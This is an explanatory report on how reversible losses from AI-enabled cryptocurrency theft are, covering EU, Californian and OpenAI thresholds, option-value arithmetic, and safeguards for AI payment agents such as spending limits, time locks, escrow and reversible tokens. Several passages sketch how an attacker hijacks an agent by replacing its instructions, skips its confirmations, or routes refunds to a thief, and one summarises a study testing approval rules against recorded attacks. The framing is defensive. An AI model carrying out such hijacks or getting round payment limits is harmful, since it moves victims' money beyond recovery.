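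Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems. The Commission must consider, among other factors, how easily people could correct or reverse a system's outcome with the technical means available. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The clause doesn't mention property, so a purely financial loss could count as easily reversible, though property is arguably covered because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it. Article 7 is of limited use against thieves because it covers systems by their intended use. The rules for the listed uses apply only from December 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*.

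Anthropic applies the idea to individual actions in the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how severe, reversible and likely a harm would be, and how many people it would affect. This is more directly useful to an agent with access to money than a test for whole categories of risk, because the agent can find out before it pays whether anyone could undo the payment.

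### Loss before or after recovery

California set a much lower threshold than OpenAI. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the most powerful AI models, will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the incident must involve help with chemical, biological or similar weapons, a crime that the model commits autonomously, or a loss of control over the model. Theft by someone who only asks a model for advice probably falls outside the definition, regardless of the amount stolen.

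The definition doesn't mention recovery. On the most natural reading, a victim loses property when the thief takes it, and a later return doesn't change that. Someone could still argue that money returned the next morning was never lost. American law has no single answer. Federal sentencing guidelines, for example, generally subtract from the loss any money that a fraudster gave back before anyone detected the crime, but not money that the police recover later.

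So far, the choice between counting gross and net losses would have made no difference. Binance would have had to recover more than 84% of the stolen money for its net loss to fall below $1 billion. Bybit would have had to recover almost a third, but it recovered less than 3%.

Thresholds that trigger legal duties should be based on the loss before recovery. Courts may take years to return money, so a company that had to subtract returned funds would not know for years whether it had met the threshold. It would also be tempted to subtract frozen funds in the meantime. Loss after recovery is the better measure for comparing safeguards, because a freeze that leads to repayment reduces the harm, and the loss before recovery does not reflect that.

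An earlier draft of the bill covered "damage to rights in money or property" and required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Under that wording, customers whose money was frozen for a year could have argued that the freeze damaged their rights even though they eventually got everything back. That argument is harder to make under the final wording, which appears in a later analysis by the committee. The law also excludes falls in the value of a company's shares, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, so the damage a theft does to investors' confidence doesn't count toward the billion dollars.

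A larger gap is that the threshold applies only to a single incident. If AI agents carried out 10,000 separate thefts of $138,703 each, the median loss CertiK recorded in early 2026, they would take about $1.39 billion in total, but no single theft would come near the threshold. It is unclear whether 10,000 thefts by copies of one model count as a single incident. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and could settle both questions.

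OpenAI adopted the same figure in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of "property damages or losses" in one incident. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company considers the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its description of that step doesn't mention whether anyone could undo the harm.

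The EU code uses irreversibility to set reporting deadlines. Signatories must notify the EU's AI Office within two days of learning that their model was involved in an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to property. A theft by hacking would normally fall under the five-day limit, but a deepfake fraud like the one at Arup, in which nobody broke into a computer, might fall under the 15-day limit. Both deadlines come long after a typical thief has moved the money, so the reports are too late to help the victim stop the theft, though regulators can learn from them.

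Signatories must update their reports at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The updates could track how much money was frozen, seized and returned, but the code requires only a description of the harm and the victims. A company resolves an incident by taking corrective measures, which include putting the harm right "if possible", so it can close the case while the victims' money is still missing.

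### Why a choice that cannot be undone costs more

Economists have a precise reason to be more careful with irreversible choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it in its natural state. Developers can't restore the land once they build on it, but if they wait, they will know more and can still build. Building now gives up the ability to act on that knowledge, and economists call the value of that ability *option value*. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, similarly shows that a planner who treats the average outcome as certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

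Suppose a developer has built an AI model that finds flaws in payment software. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy and the developer can never recall the weights. In the first year, publishing would bring $3 million in benefits. In the second year, there is a 75% chance that the model mainly helps defenders, with a net benefit of $10 million, and a 25% chance that it mainly helps thieves, with a net harm of $14 million. After a year of private testing, the developer will know which is true.

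Publishing now is worth, in millions of dollars,

3 + (0.75 × 10) − (0.25 × 14) = 7

If the developer waits a year and then publishes whatever the tests find, it loses the first year's benefit and gets 4. Judged by these averages, waiting looks like a mistake. But a developer who waits can publish only if the model turns out to help defenders, and that is worth

0.75 × 10 = 7.5

so waiting is better by half a million dollars. The option value is the difference between 7.5 and 4, or $3.5 million. If the developer could recall the weights, it could publish now, withdraw them if thieves benefited, and gain 3 + 7.5, or $10.5 million. Without that ability, its best choice is to wait, which is worth $7.5 million. Irreversibility therefore costs this developer $3 million, even though nothing in the calculation assumes a dislike of risk.

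The result depends on how informative the tests are. If they gave the wrong answer a fifth of the time, waiting would be worth only $5.3 million and the developer should publish now. If they were completely uninformative, the option value would be zero. The case for delay therefore depends on how good the plan is for learning something during it.

An assessor should ask separately whether victims can recover their money and whether the developer can reverse its decision to make the model available, because option value depends on the second question. If thieves use a company's online AI service to steal $100 million in ether, the loss is probably permanent, but the company can still shut off their access the next day. If they use a model's published weights to steal $100 million from a bank, the bank may get much of the money back, but nobody can withdraw the weights.

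In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on this economics to argue that societies should be willing to pay extra, up to a limit, to keep their options open while they learn more about a risk of irreversible harm. He distinguished this reason from another, which is that some things, such as a species or a sacred place, have no substitute. Money does have a substitute, since a victim who gets back a different 100 dollars has lost only time. The second reason therefore applies only to the consequences of the theft.

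### Estimating the harm that remains

An assessor can combine these considerations in one estimate:

residual harm = L(1 − R) + D + E

L is the stolen value and R is the recovered share, which counts only money returned to victims. D is the cost of waiting for that money, and E is the harm that repayment can't undo. (OpenAI's "residual risk" is something else, the risk left after a developer's safeguards.)

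The cost of waiting depends on what the victim could have done with the money. If a company has to borrow at 10% a year while it waits, a dollar returned after 18 months is worth about 87 cents on the day of the theft, so the delay costs the company about 13 cents per returned dollar. This calculation understates the harm to a victim who can't borrow. A small firm that can't pay its staff may close long before a court returns its money, and that loss belongs in E.

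For thefts by North Korea, the largest part of E is the harm from how the government spends the proceeds, including on its weapons programs. This harm depends on how much the thieves can spend, which has little to do with how much the victims get back. If stolen money is frozen but never returned, the victims still lose all of it, but the thieves can't spend it. If the thieves end up with K dollars to spend, and each dollar causes w dollars of harm to other people, this part of E is w × K.

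Nobody knows w, so an assessor should give a range. It may be close to zero for a thief who buys cars and apartments. For a weapons program it could be well above one, or low if the government would have paid for the program anyway and the stolen money only frees funds for something else.

The table compares two hypothetical thefts of $100 million by a state, one of stablecoins and one of ether. It splits the stablecoin theft into two cases to separate the effect of the token from that of the issuer's speed. With a fast response, the issuer freezes 90%, about the share of the stolen stablecoins that issuers froze after the Binance theft. With a slow response, it freezes 30%, close to the share left in Ethereum addresses that Tether froze between eight and 30 days after the first deposit. For ether, exchanges happen to stop 5%. In every case, victims receive 80% of the stopped money after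 18 months, the thieves keep 40% of the rest after laundering, and w is 1.

| In millions of dollars | Stablecoins, fast freeze | Stablecoins, slow freeze | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 30 | 5 |
| Returned after 18 months | 72 | 24 | 4 |
| Never returned, L(1 − R) | 28 | 76 | 96 |
| Cost of delay, D | 9.6 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Spent by the thieves, E | 4 | 28 | 38 |
| Residual harm | 41.6 | 107.2 | 134.5 |

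Stealing stablecoins does less than a third as much harm as stealing ether if the issuer freezes the tokens quickly, and four fifths as much if it freezes them slowly. A risk assessment that gives credit for "freezable" tokens without considering how quickly the issuer acts would be mostly wrong about the slow case. In two of the three columns, the harm is greater than the sum stolen because victims lose the money and other people suffer from how the thieves spend it.

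The 80% assumption is generous. Cetus got back everything that Sui's validators stopped, but victims in Blockaid's sample got back only about a tenth of the stopped money. If victims receive only a tenth here, residual harm rises to $96.2 million for the fast freeze and $137.6 million for ether. The gap between them shrinks from about $93 million to $41 million, of which $34 million comes from keeping money out of the thieves' hands. A freeze that returns little to the victims therefore achieves very little if the thief is an ordinary criminal and w is zero, but it is still very valuable if the thief is a weapons program.

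An estimate of the harm should value stolen and recovered funds as of the same date. If the price of ether doubles while a court decides the case, victims who get half their coins back receive as many dollars as they lost, and the theft would seem to have done no harm. Valuing everything on the day of the theft avoids this, but an assessor should also report the number of coins returned, since the owners might have kept their coins if they had not been stolen.

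### Degrees of reversal and other people's money

Treating harms as either reversible or irreversible misdescribes almost every case so far. The coins stolen from Bitfinex, for example, were still undistributed after nine and a half years. Discounted at 10% a year, a dollar returned after that long was worth about 40 cents on the day of the theft. Measuring the share recovered and the cost of the delay avoids the need for a cutoff, although laws still need one. If lawmakers define reversibility, they should specify a period, for example by using the share of the loss returned within a year, because a harm that is reversible in principle may take a decade to reverse.

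When a company reimburses its customers from its own money, the term L(1 − R) doesn't change, because replenishment doesn't count as recovery. An assessor who asked only whether Binance's customers lost coins would score the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at almost zero.

Who bears a loss still matters. A large company can absorb $100 million more easily than 10,000 savers can absorb $10,000 each, and some of the savers might lose their homes. Replenishment therefore reduces D and E even though it does not change L(1 − R). An assessment should show the loss separately for the first victims and for whoever ended up paying. It should also cover whether the payer could absorb a second such loss, since the Binance theft was several times larger than the company's emergency reserve.

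### Many attacks at once

Recovery rates come mostly from thefts that happened one at a time, and they may not hold if AI lets criminals commit hundreds at once. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team handled 3,900 cases in 2025, or about 11 a day. Issuers check evidence before they freeze an address, and Arbitrum's council needs nine people to agree. In a surge of thefts, all of them would have to choose which victims to help first while thieves moved the other victims' money.

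Suppose thieves carry out 100 thefts of $1 million on the same afternoon. Responders recover half the money in any case they reach in time, but they can reach only 20. They recover $10 million, so the recovered share is 10% instead of 50%, and the loss is $90 million instead of the $50 million that the average rate would predict. For n simultaneous thefts and a capacity of m cases, the share is

R = R₁ × m/n

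when n is larger than m, where R₁ is the recovered share in a case that responders reach. Beyond that point each extra theft adds its full value to the loss.

In practice, responders would probably deal with the largest thefts first, which would save more money than this calculation suggests but would leave victims of the smallest thefts with nothing. Software could also raise m, at the risk of freezing honest people's money. A shared weakness could make the result much worse. For example, thieves who stole the keys an issuer uses to block addresses could disable freezes for every victim at once. The EU code's contributing characteristics include risks that outpace mitigations and risks that set off others, so a signatory has grounds to examine this case. An assessment of a model that could automate theft should use the share of funds expected to be recovered during a wave of attacks, which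 will usually be lower than last year's average.

### Confidence in reversal

People may take more risks with money if they believe it can be recovered after a theft. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent control $400,000 and expects to recover nothing if the money is stolen. Its bank then introduces a procedure that recovers half of stolen funds, so the firm raises the agent's limit to $1 million. A theft of the full amount now costs the firm $500,000 after recovery instead of $400,000, even though the procedure works. The extra access may still be worth it to the firm, but an assessor who assumed that the limit would stay at $400,000 would have expected the loss to fall to $200,000.

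Britain's experience with refunds is mildly reassuring on this point, since payment firms rejected few claims on the grounds of customer carelessness, and fraud fell. But those firms had to pay the refunds and could stop suspicious payments. By contrast, if an AI developer releases a model on the assumption that issuers and police will recover stolen funds, and they don't, other people bear the loss. The developer therefore has less reason than a British bank to check the assumption, and outside auditors should ask for the evidence.

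### How much extra weight

Some risk assessors may want to count an unrecoverable dollar more heavily than a recoverable one. The residual-harm estimate already does this to some extent, because it counts a lost dollar in full and a returned dollar only for the delay. Multiplying the result by a further factor for irreversibility would be double counting. Extra weight is easier to justify for decisions the developer can't reverse, where the option value indicates how much to add, and for specific consequences of the theft, which belong in E.

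An assessor who gives irreversible losses too much weight will ban useful services. Suppose an AI payment agent would save its users $5 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million in ether that nobody will recover. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so users gain $4 million a year on average. If irreversible losses count double, the agent is still worth using. If they count ten times, the expected loss is treated as $10 million a year, and the assessor would ban a service that saves people five times what they can expect to lose. An infinite weight would rule out any action with even a tiny chance of permanent harm, including ordinary wire transfers.

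Refusing to act can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an activity until they know it is safe. If every option carries some risk, such a rule forbids all of them, including doing nothing. A ban on AI tools that find flaws in smart contracts might prevent some thefts. But in tests, such tools also found flaws that real thieves had used, so a ban could permanently cost developers money by keeping them from finding these flaws first.

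An assessor can calculate the weight at which the decision would change instead of choosing a weight in advance. For the payment agent, that weight is 5. The users might reasonably use a weight of 5 if $100 million were everything they had, but the reason would be the size of the loss, and it would apply equally to a loss that took years to reverse. If the loss were spread over a million users at $100 each, a weight much above 1 would be hard to defend, unless the thieves would spend the money on weapons.

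## Building reversal into systems that AI agents can use

The owner of an AI agent can reduce losses from theft in advance by limiting what the agent may spend, delaying its payments or paying through a system with a refund procedure. Each measure works against only some thefts and makes payments slower, more expensive or less convenient for users.

### Small accounts and spending limits

The simplest protection is to give the agent its own account and keep little money in it. In late May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated accounts, where an agent can trade a set sum without a person approving each transaction. By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, according to The Information. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total.

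A separate account caps the total loss, and an hourly spending limit makes the loss depend on how long the theft goes unnoticed. Suppose the small firm's agent controls $100,000 and can send at most $1,000 an hour. If the firm takes three hours to notice that someone has hijacked the agent, it loses $3,000 instead of the full $100,000. The limit also prevents the agent from paying a genuine $20,000 invoice on time, so a person has to do it.

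The bank, exchange or wallet has to enforce limits on an AI agent, because an attacker who replaces the agent's instructions also removes any limit that exists only in them. The exchange Bybit lets owners of its AI sub-accounts cap the assets in the account, the size of transfers and the *leverage* (how much the agent can borrow to enlarge its bets).

Binance set fewer limits on Agent OS, which it launched in August 2026 to connect agents such as ChatGPT and Claude Code to its trading and payment systems. According to the technology site tbreak, trading on the exchange has no cap, so an agent can lose whatever the user puts in its sub-account. Only the separate agent wallet has daily limits, including $50,000 for swaps and $20 for x402, a scheme for small automatic payments. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* adds that there is no built-in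 loss limit, which would stop an agent from trading after it had lost a set amount.

The missing limit matters most when an agent trades with borrowed money, which Agent OS allows. If an agent holds a position ten times the size of its balance, a 10% fall in the price wipes out the balance. A 5% loss limit would close the position after the price had fallen by about half a percent.

Binance says in its documentation that agents can never send money out of the sub-account, though tbreak describes the block as a default that users can change. Even a permanent block doesn't stop thieves who take the money through trades. A thief can offer a rarely traded coin at far above its usual price and have the hijacked agent buy it. In March 2018, thieves with stolen login details used Binance customers' money to drive up the price of Viacoin, a coin they were selling from their own accounts. Binance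 blocked the thieves' withdrawals and was able to reverse the trades because the money was still on its own books.

Binance also uses confirmation as a safeguard. According to its documentation, the agent restates each order and waits for the user's approval, but tbreak reports that users can let the agent run without this step. If only the agent enforces it, a hijacked agent can skip it. Binance also offers an emergency stop that disconnects all agents and cancels their orders and positions, but the user has to notice the problem first. Binance disclaims responsibility for losses from agents' decisions.

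Users also tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Interrupting the agent can work for code, but it can't stop a payment that is already final.

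In October, thieves misused one of Binance's internal AI tools, and limits on customers' agents would not have protected the company. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, listed an overly broad deployment permission among the weaknesses the thieves exploited, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Companies also need to restrict what their own tools and staff accounts can reach.

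### Time locks and cancel keys

A *time lock* delays a payment for a fixed period so that the owner has time to stop it. On a blockchain, the owner keeps the money in a contract called a vault, and the agent's key can only request a withdrawal. The vault releases the money when the period ends, unless the owner first cancels the withdrawal with a second key, the *cancel key*.

If a thief hijacks the agent at 2 am and requests a delayed withdrawal of $50,000, the owner can cancel it in the morning and give the agent a new key, without help from an issuer, a court or the thief. OpenZeppelin, which publishes code for smart contracts, offers vault code that delays withdrawals without requiring a privileged account to approve them. But a delay helps only if the owner hears about the request and can stop it.

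Thieves can steal the cancel key as well. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) raises this objection to Reversecoin, a blockchain project from 2015. Each Reversecoin account had an offline key that could either reverse a pending payment or confirm it immediately. A thief who stole that key, or tricked the owner into using it, could skip the waiting period.

The remedy is a key that can cancel payments but not confirm them. A thief who steals only that key can block the firm's payments but can't take any money. A thief with both keys still has to wait, and in the meantime the owner can cancel the withdrawal with a copy of the cancel key. But the thief can also cancel the owner's withdrawals, so neither can get the money out, and the thief might demand a bounty to end the standoff. To prevent this, the owner can keep a third key offline that can only move the whole balance to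 a backup address, which the owner chose when setting up the vault. Nobody needs the third key for daily business, so it is easier to protect than the other two.

### How long to wait

The right delay depends on how quickly the owner would notice a theft and what waiting costs. Let m be the median time to notice, and suppose that detection is *exponential*, meaning that an unnoticed theft is equally likely to come to light in any hour, however long it has gone on. The chance that the owner notices within d hours is then

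1 − 2^(−d/m)

If the median is two hours, a one-hour delay catches 29% of thefts and a one-day delay catches 99.98%.

A longer delay always catches more thefts, so only the cost of waiting can justify a shorter one. Let V be the size of the payment, q the chance that it is a theft, and c the cost of each hour's wait as a share of the payment. The expected cost is

V × (q × 2^(−d/m) + c × d)

The first term is the loss from thefts that the owner notices too late, and the second is the cost of waiting. The total is lowest at

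d = m × log₂(q × ln 2 / (m × c))

or at no delay if that number is negative.

Suppose the firm's agent wants to pay $10,000 to a new supplier, and one such payment in 1,000 is a theft. If the only cost of waiting is interest at 10% a year, each hour of delay costs about 11 cents. If the supplier won't ship until the money arrives, each hour might cost $1.

| Delay | Thefts caught | Expected theft loss | Total cost at 11 cents an hour | Total cost at $1 an hour |
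|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 hour | 29% | $7.07 | $7.19 | $8.07 |
| 4 hours | 75% | $2.50 | $2.96 | $6.50 |
| 10 hours | 97% | $0.31 | $1.45 | $10.31 |
| 24 hours | 99.98% | Less than a cent | $2.74 | $24.00 |

If waiting is cheap, the best delay is about ten hours. If waiting costs $1 an hour, the best delay is about three and a half hours, and a full day's delay costs more than no delay. If waiting costs more than about $3.47 an hour, the firm should pay immediately and accept the risk.

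The firm can also vary the delay by recipient. If only one payment in 100,000 to its usual suppliers is a theft, the expected loss on $10,000 is 10 cents, which is less than one hour's interest, so those payments should go through at once. Delaying only payments to new recipients therefore keeps most of the protection at a small part of the cost. The agent must not be able to add names to the list of usual suppliers, or a hijacker would add their own.

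Detection times don't really follow an exponential distribution. Bangladesh Bank's thieves benefited from a weekend, and someone who strikes on a Friday night can expect nobody to be watching for hours. Victims also take much longer to notice a deception than a break-in. Suppose that in a fifth of thefts the agent has paid a convincing false invoice, and that the firm takes a median of 20 days to discover this. With a one-day delay, the firm would then catch about 81% of thefts in time instead of nearly all, and extending the delay to two days would hardly help. Checking the recipient helps more than waiting in these cases.

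### Withdrawal limits and circuit breakers

An exchange or lending service can't make every customer wait ten hours, but it can limit how much money leaves in total. In 2023 developers proposed ERC-7265, a standard for adding a *circuit breaker* to Ethereum contracts. A team sets a limit for each asset, and the contract intervenes when withdrawals exceed it. Meir Bank of Fluid Protocol, one of the standard's proponents, argued that it would stop attackers from draining a contract in seconds, according to The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*.

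QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* explains that the limit is a percentage of the assets rather than a fixed sum, so nobody has to update it as the service grows. Once withdrawals pass the limit, the contract either rejects further withdrawals or holds the money for later settlement, depending on which option the team chose.

Suppose a service holds $100 million and lets 10% leave each hour. A thief gets $10 million at once and then has to wait. If the limit simply resets every hour and nobody intervenes, the thief has about 34% of the money after four hours, the time Binance took to cut off its thieves. A circuit breaker like this slows the theft, but someone still has to stop it. The limit must also be part of the contract or wallet that releases the money. Binance's suspension of withdrawals failed because the thieves weren't using the software that it stopped.

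The main drawback is that the limit can block honest customers when many of them want to withdraw at once. Aave's depositors withdrew more than $6 billion after the KelpDAO theft, and a strict limit would have stopped many of them from getting their money out. Customers who know about the limit also have a reason to withdraw before others do, so a mere rumor could trigger the breaker. Someone with enough money could trigger it on purpose. In the example, a person who deposited $12 million one day and withdrew most of it the next would use up the hourly limit and block everyone else, at little cost beyond fees.

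Adoption has been slow, partly because many contracts call one another within a single transaction and fail if a withdrawal doesn't arrive immediately. The standard is also meant for contracts whose code someone can replace, which rules out 72% of the robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues collected.

People can also impose limits by hand. The collapse of Stream Finance, a cryptocurrency investment platform, pushed down the price of two tokens that the lending service Compound accepted as collateral. Compound's risk adviser proposed a freeze on further borrowing. According to the security firm Sigma Prime, the freeze stopped holders of the falling tokens from borrowing against them and leaving other users with the loss. Sigma Prime also recommends that new services limit how much money they accept at first, which caps the loss from an undiscovered flaw.

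### Escrow

Escrow keeps money recoverable after the agent has paid. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) describes an escrow contract. The buyer pays the contract, which records the seller's address, the amount and a refund address. If the seller refuses a refund, the buyer can appeal to an arbiter. The arbiter decides how long the contract holds the money, and can send a refund only to the recorded refund address. Once the holding period ends, the seller can withdraw the money without the arbiter's consent.

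If the firm's agent buys $100 of printer ink from a fake shop, the firm can complain that nothing arrived and get its money back. If the arbiter let the shop withdraw the money early for a fee, the arbiter can pay the refund itself and record a debt to be repaid from the shop's future sales. A fake shop won't have future sales to repay the debt, so the arbiter has reason to check sellers before offering them early withdrawals.

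Escrow is much weaker against a hijacked agent. The thief will have the agent pay an ordinary address unless the wallet forbids payments outside escrow. Even if it does, the buyer names the refund address with each payment, so the agent could buy from an honest shop, give the thief's address for refunds and then ask for one. The owner should set the refund address in the wallet, where the agent can't change it.

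Sellers bear most of the cost. A shop that takes $10,000 a day and waits 30 days for its money has $300,000 tied up, which at 10% interest costs $30,000 a year. If the arbiter holds back only 5% of receipts, Circle's example figure, the cost falls to $1,500. Sellers also pay higher network fees, because withdrawing 100 payments costs about ten times as much as withdrawing ten, even if their total value is the same. Circle warns that a dishonest arbiter could buy goods through another address and approve its own refunds.

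### Reversible tokens

Kaili Wang, one of the researchers behind Circle's escrow contract, had earlier worked with colleagues at Stanford on a more ambitious idea, ERC-20R. It is a version of the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow, but it gives victims perhaps four days to have a transfer reversed.

The victim files a request with evidence and a deposit. Software randomly picks a panel of judges, for instance 12 from a large pool. If the evidence convinces them, the contract freezes the tokens. The judges then hold a trial that may last weeks or months, after which they either return the tokens to the victim or lift the freeze.

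The contract follows the tokens from account to account. If a thief steals 100 tokens, sends 25 to each of two other accounts and keeps 50, the contract freezes 50 in the thief's account and 25 in each of the others. If the owner of one of those accounts has already spent the tokens, the contract freezes that amount in the accounts that received them, starting with the latest payment.

Honest people can lose money when a contract freezes stolen tokens that have already been spent. Suppose a shop has ten tokens, receives ten stolen ones, pays ten to a supplier and then pays ten to an employee. The contract freezes the employee's tokens and leaves the supplier's alone. Wang and colleagues concede that there is no correct choice of whose tokens to freeze, because nobody can tell which ten were stolen.

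The design makes it much harder to swap stolen tokens for ether, the step that prevented many recoveries. Each account has separate balances for recent tokens and for those whose dispute period has ended. People selling ether won't want recent tokens, because the judges might take them back, so the thief has to wait four days. The contract can't freeze a transfer more than four days old, so if the judges take two days to approve a freeze, the victim has only two days to report the theft. Thefts in early 2026 took an average of 17.7 hours to become public. If victims took that long on average to report, and reporting times were exponentially distributed, about 93% would report within two days.

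People could also use the procedure to take back honest payments. An earlier reversible token let senders recall money for 30 days without giving a reason, so a customer could pay for a service and take the money back on day 28. Wang and colleagues require evidence, and a claimant whose request the judges reject loses the deposit. If a false claim for an amount V succeeds with probability s, the deposit K deters it only when

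K > sV / (1 − s)

For a $10,000 payment and a 5% chance of success, the deposit must be more than $526. If AI-generated evidence raised that chance to 20%, the deposit would have to be more than $2,500, which someone who has just been robbed may not have.

A thief might also bribe the judges. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the judges' identities secret, even from one another, until all have voted. They admit this makes bribery harder but not impossible. A thief could, for example, publicly promise to pay any judge who turns out to have voted in the thief's favor.

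Circle's plan for reversible payments is much more modest. In 2025 its president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times that there could be some reversibility for fraud "provided all the parties agree". Unlock Blockchain reports that Arc, Circle's blockchain, would add a layer for counter-payments, much like card refunds, rather than roll back transactions. This would help with mistakes and disputes between honest businesses, but not with theft, because a thief would not agree to return the money. Tarbert (2026), in *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, told a congressional committee that technical finality is not the same as legal finality. A court may therefore order repayment of a transfer that is final on the network.

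### Consent and disputed payments

When an agent's payment goes wrong, the owner's chance of a refund depends on what the owner agreed to and on who can prove it. Visa and Mastercard announced programs for agents in April 2025. The card company issues a *token*, a substitute card number that works only for one agent and within limits the cardholder sets. Disputes go through the usual chargeback process. An agent that buys the wrong thing within its limits is a harder case, because the cardholder authorized the agent and the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

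Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records consent in more detail, using digitally signed statements called *mandates* that others can check. A user who is present signs a mandate listing the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to shop alone signs one in advance that sets conditions, such as running shoes for at most $120. Another mandate tells the payment network and the bank that an agent was involved. AP2 supplies evidence, and the rules of the card network or other payment method determine who pays.

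That evidence can help or hurt the user. If the agent spends $500 on shoes, the mandate shows that it broke its instructions. If a hijacked agent spends $119 at the attacker's own shop, the mandate suggests that the user wanted the purchase, so the user has to prove that the shoes never arrived.

The x402 scheme, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, keeps much less evidence. An agent asks a website for something, such as a weather report, and the site replies with a price and an address. The agent signs a stablecoin transfer and repeats the request with the signature attached. The signature proves that someone used the key but not that the owner wanted to pay, and x402 has no chargebacks. These weaknesses are tolerable for very small payments. Under Binance's $20 daily limit, a thief who controlled an agent for 30 days could take at most $600 through x402.

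| Scheme | Record of consent | Who usually bears a disputed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard programs | A card token for one agent, with limits | The shop or the card issuer |
| AP2 | Signed mandates | Depends on the payment method |
| x402 | A signature on a transfer | The payer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |
| Binance's Agent OS | Permissions, and confirmations if the user keeps them | The user, under Binance's terms |

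### Research on undoing agents' actions

Computer scientists have studied the wider problem of undoing whatever an agent does, including changes to files and databases. *GoEX* (2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people check the results afterward. This requires a way to undo an action or, if that is impossible, to limit the damage.

Later systems borrow from databases, which have long been able to reverse half-finished operations. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS (2026) uses a separate undo agent, which lists completed actions and reverses them if the situation has worsened. *POLAR* criticizes both because people can inspect the recovery path only after the agent has acted. Its own method looks for a recovery path before the agent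 acts and rejects the action if the prospects of recovery are too poor.

These methods work best on things the agent's owner controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state, such as its notes and beliefs, from the state of the world. Software can always restore the agent's state, but only parts of the world's. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of a file or database before any destructive action. It acknowledges that this does nothing for emails or requests to outside services, and recommends human approval for those. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the rarest capability in agents that run continuously, and finds that rollback of outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

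Another approach is to delay an irreversible action until the agent has confirmed the facts behind it. In the running example of *MemTX* (2026), an agent can't issue a refund while its conclusion that the customer is eligible is still tentative. This should prevent some mistaken payments, but an attacker who plants convincing false evidence can still get the conclusion confirmed.

How often agents do something irreversible depends on whether researchers count single actions or whole tasks. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its service. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to fix. But if each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being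 irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Anthropic says it can't tell whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) counted the tools available to agents rather than the calls agents made. They sorted 536 tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and labeled 115 (21%) irreversible. These labels are drafts, and the irreversible share may be too low. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher on the scale.

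Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether approval rules would catch attacks, using recorded runs of an AI agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that roughly separates reading from writing would have required approval before that action in 18 of them. Their own rule, which also requires approval before an agent sends anything out after reading data, would have caught all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

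Their experiments on recovery show why an undo command doesn't by itself make it safe to let an agent act alone. When they restored a file to its state before the agent's edit, they also erased a colleague's later work. Rolling back Ethereum after the Bybit theft would likewise have erased other users' later transactions, on a larger scale. A time-locked payment avoids this problem because the owner can cancel it before the money moves.

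### Neutrality and speed

Reversible tokens face the same objection about neutrality as Arbitrum's security council, because whoever chooses the judges has some power over other people's money. Payments are protected from that power only after the short dispute period ends. The objection is much weaker for spending limits and time locks, which owners apply to their own money. Escrow falls in between, because buyer and seller both accept the arbiter before the payment.

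Users may also leave for faster systems. Waiting four days costs only about 0.11% of a payment at 10% annual interest, but a trader who wants to act on a price now may refuse to wait. Thieves will encourage victims to use systems without delays. If an agent has a time-locked vault and an unrestricted second wallet, the time lock protects only the money in the vault.

Wang and colleagues expect reversibility to spread because two reversible tokens can be traded without delay, while trading a reversible token for an ordinary one involves a delay. That delay also discourages early adopters, because as long as ether and the main stablecoins have no dispute period, a new reversible token is slower to exchange for almost everything its holders want. A firm can, however, put a time lock on its own agent's vault without waiting for others to do the same.
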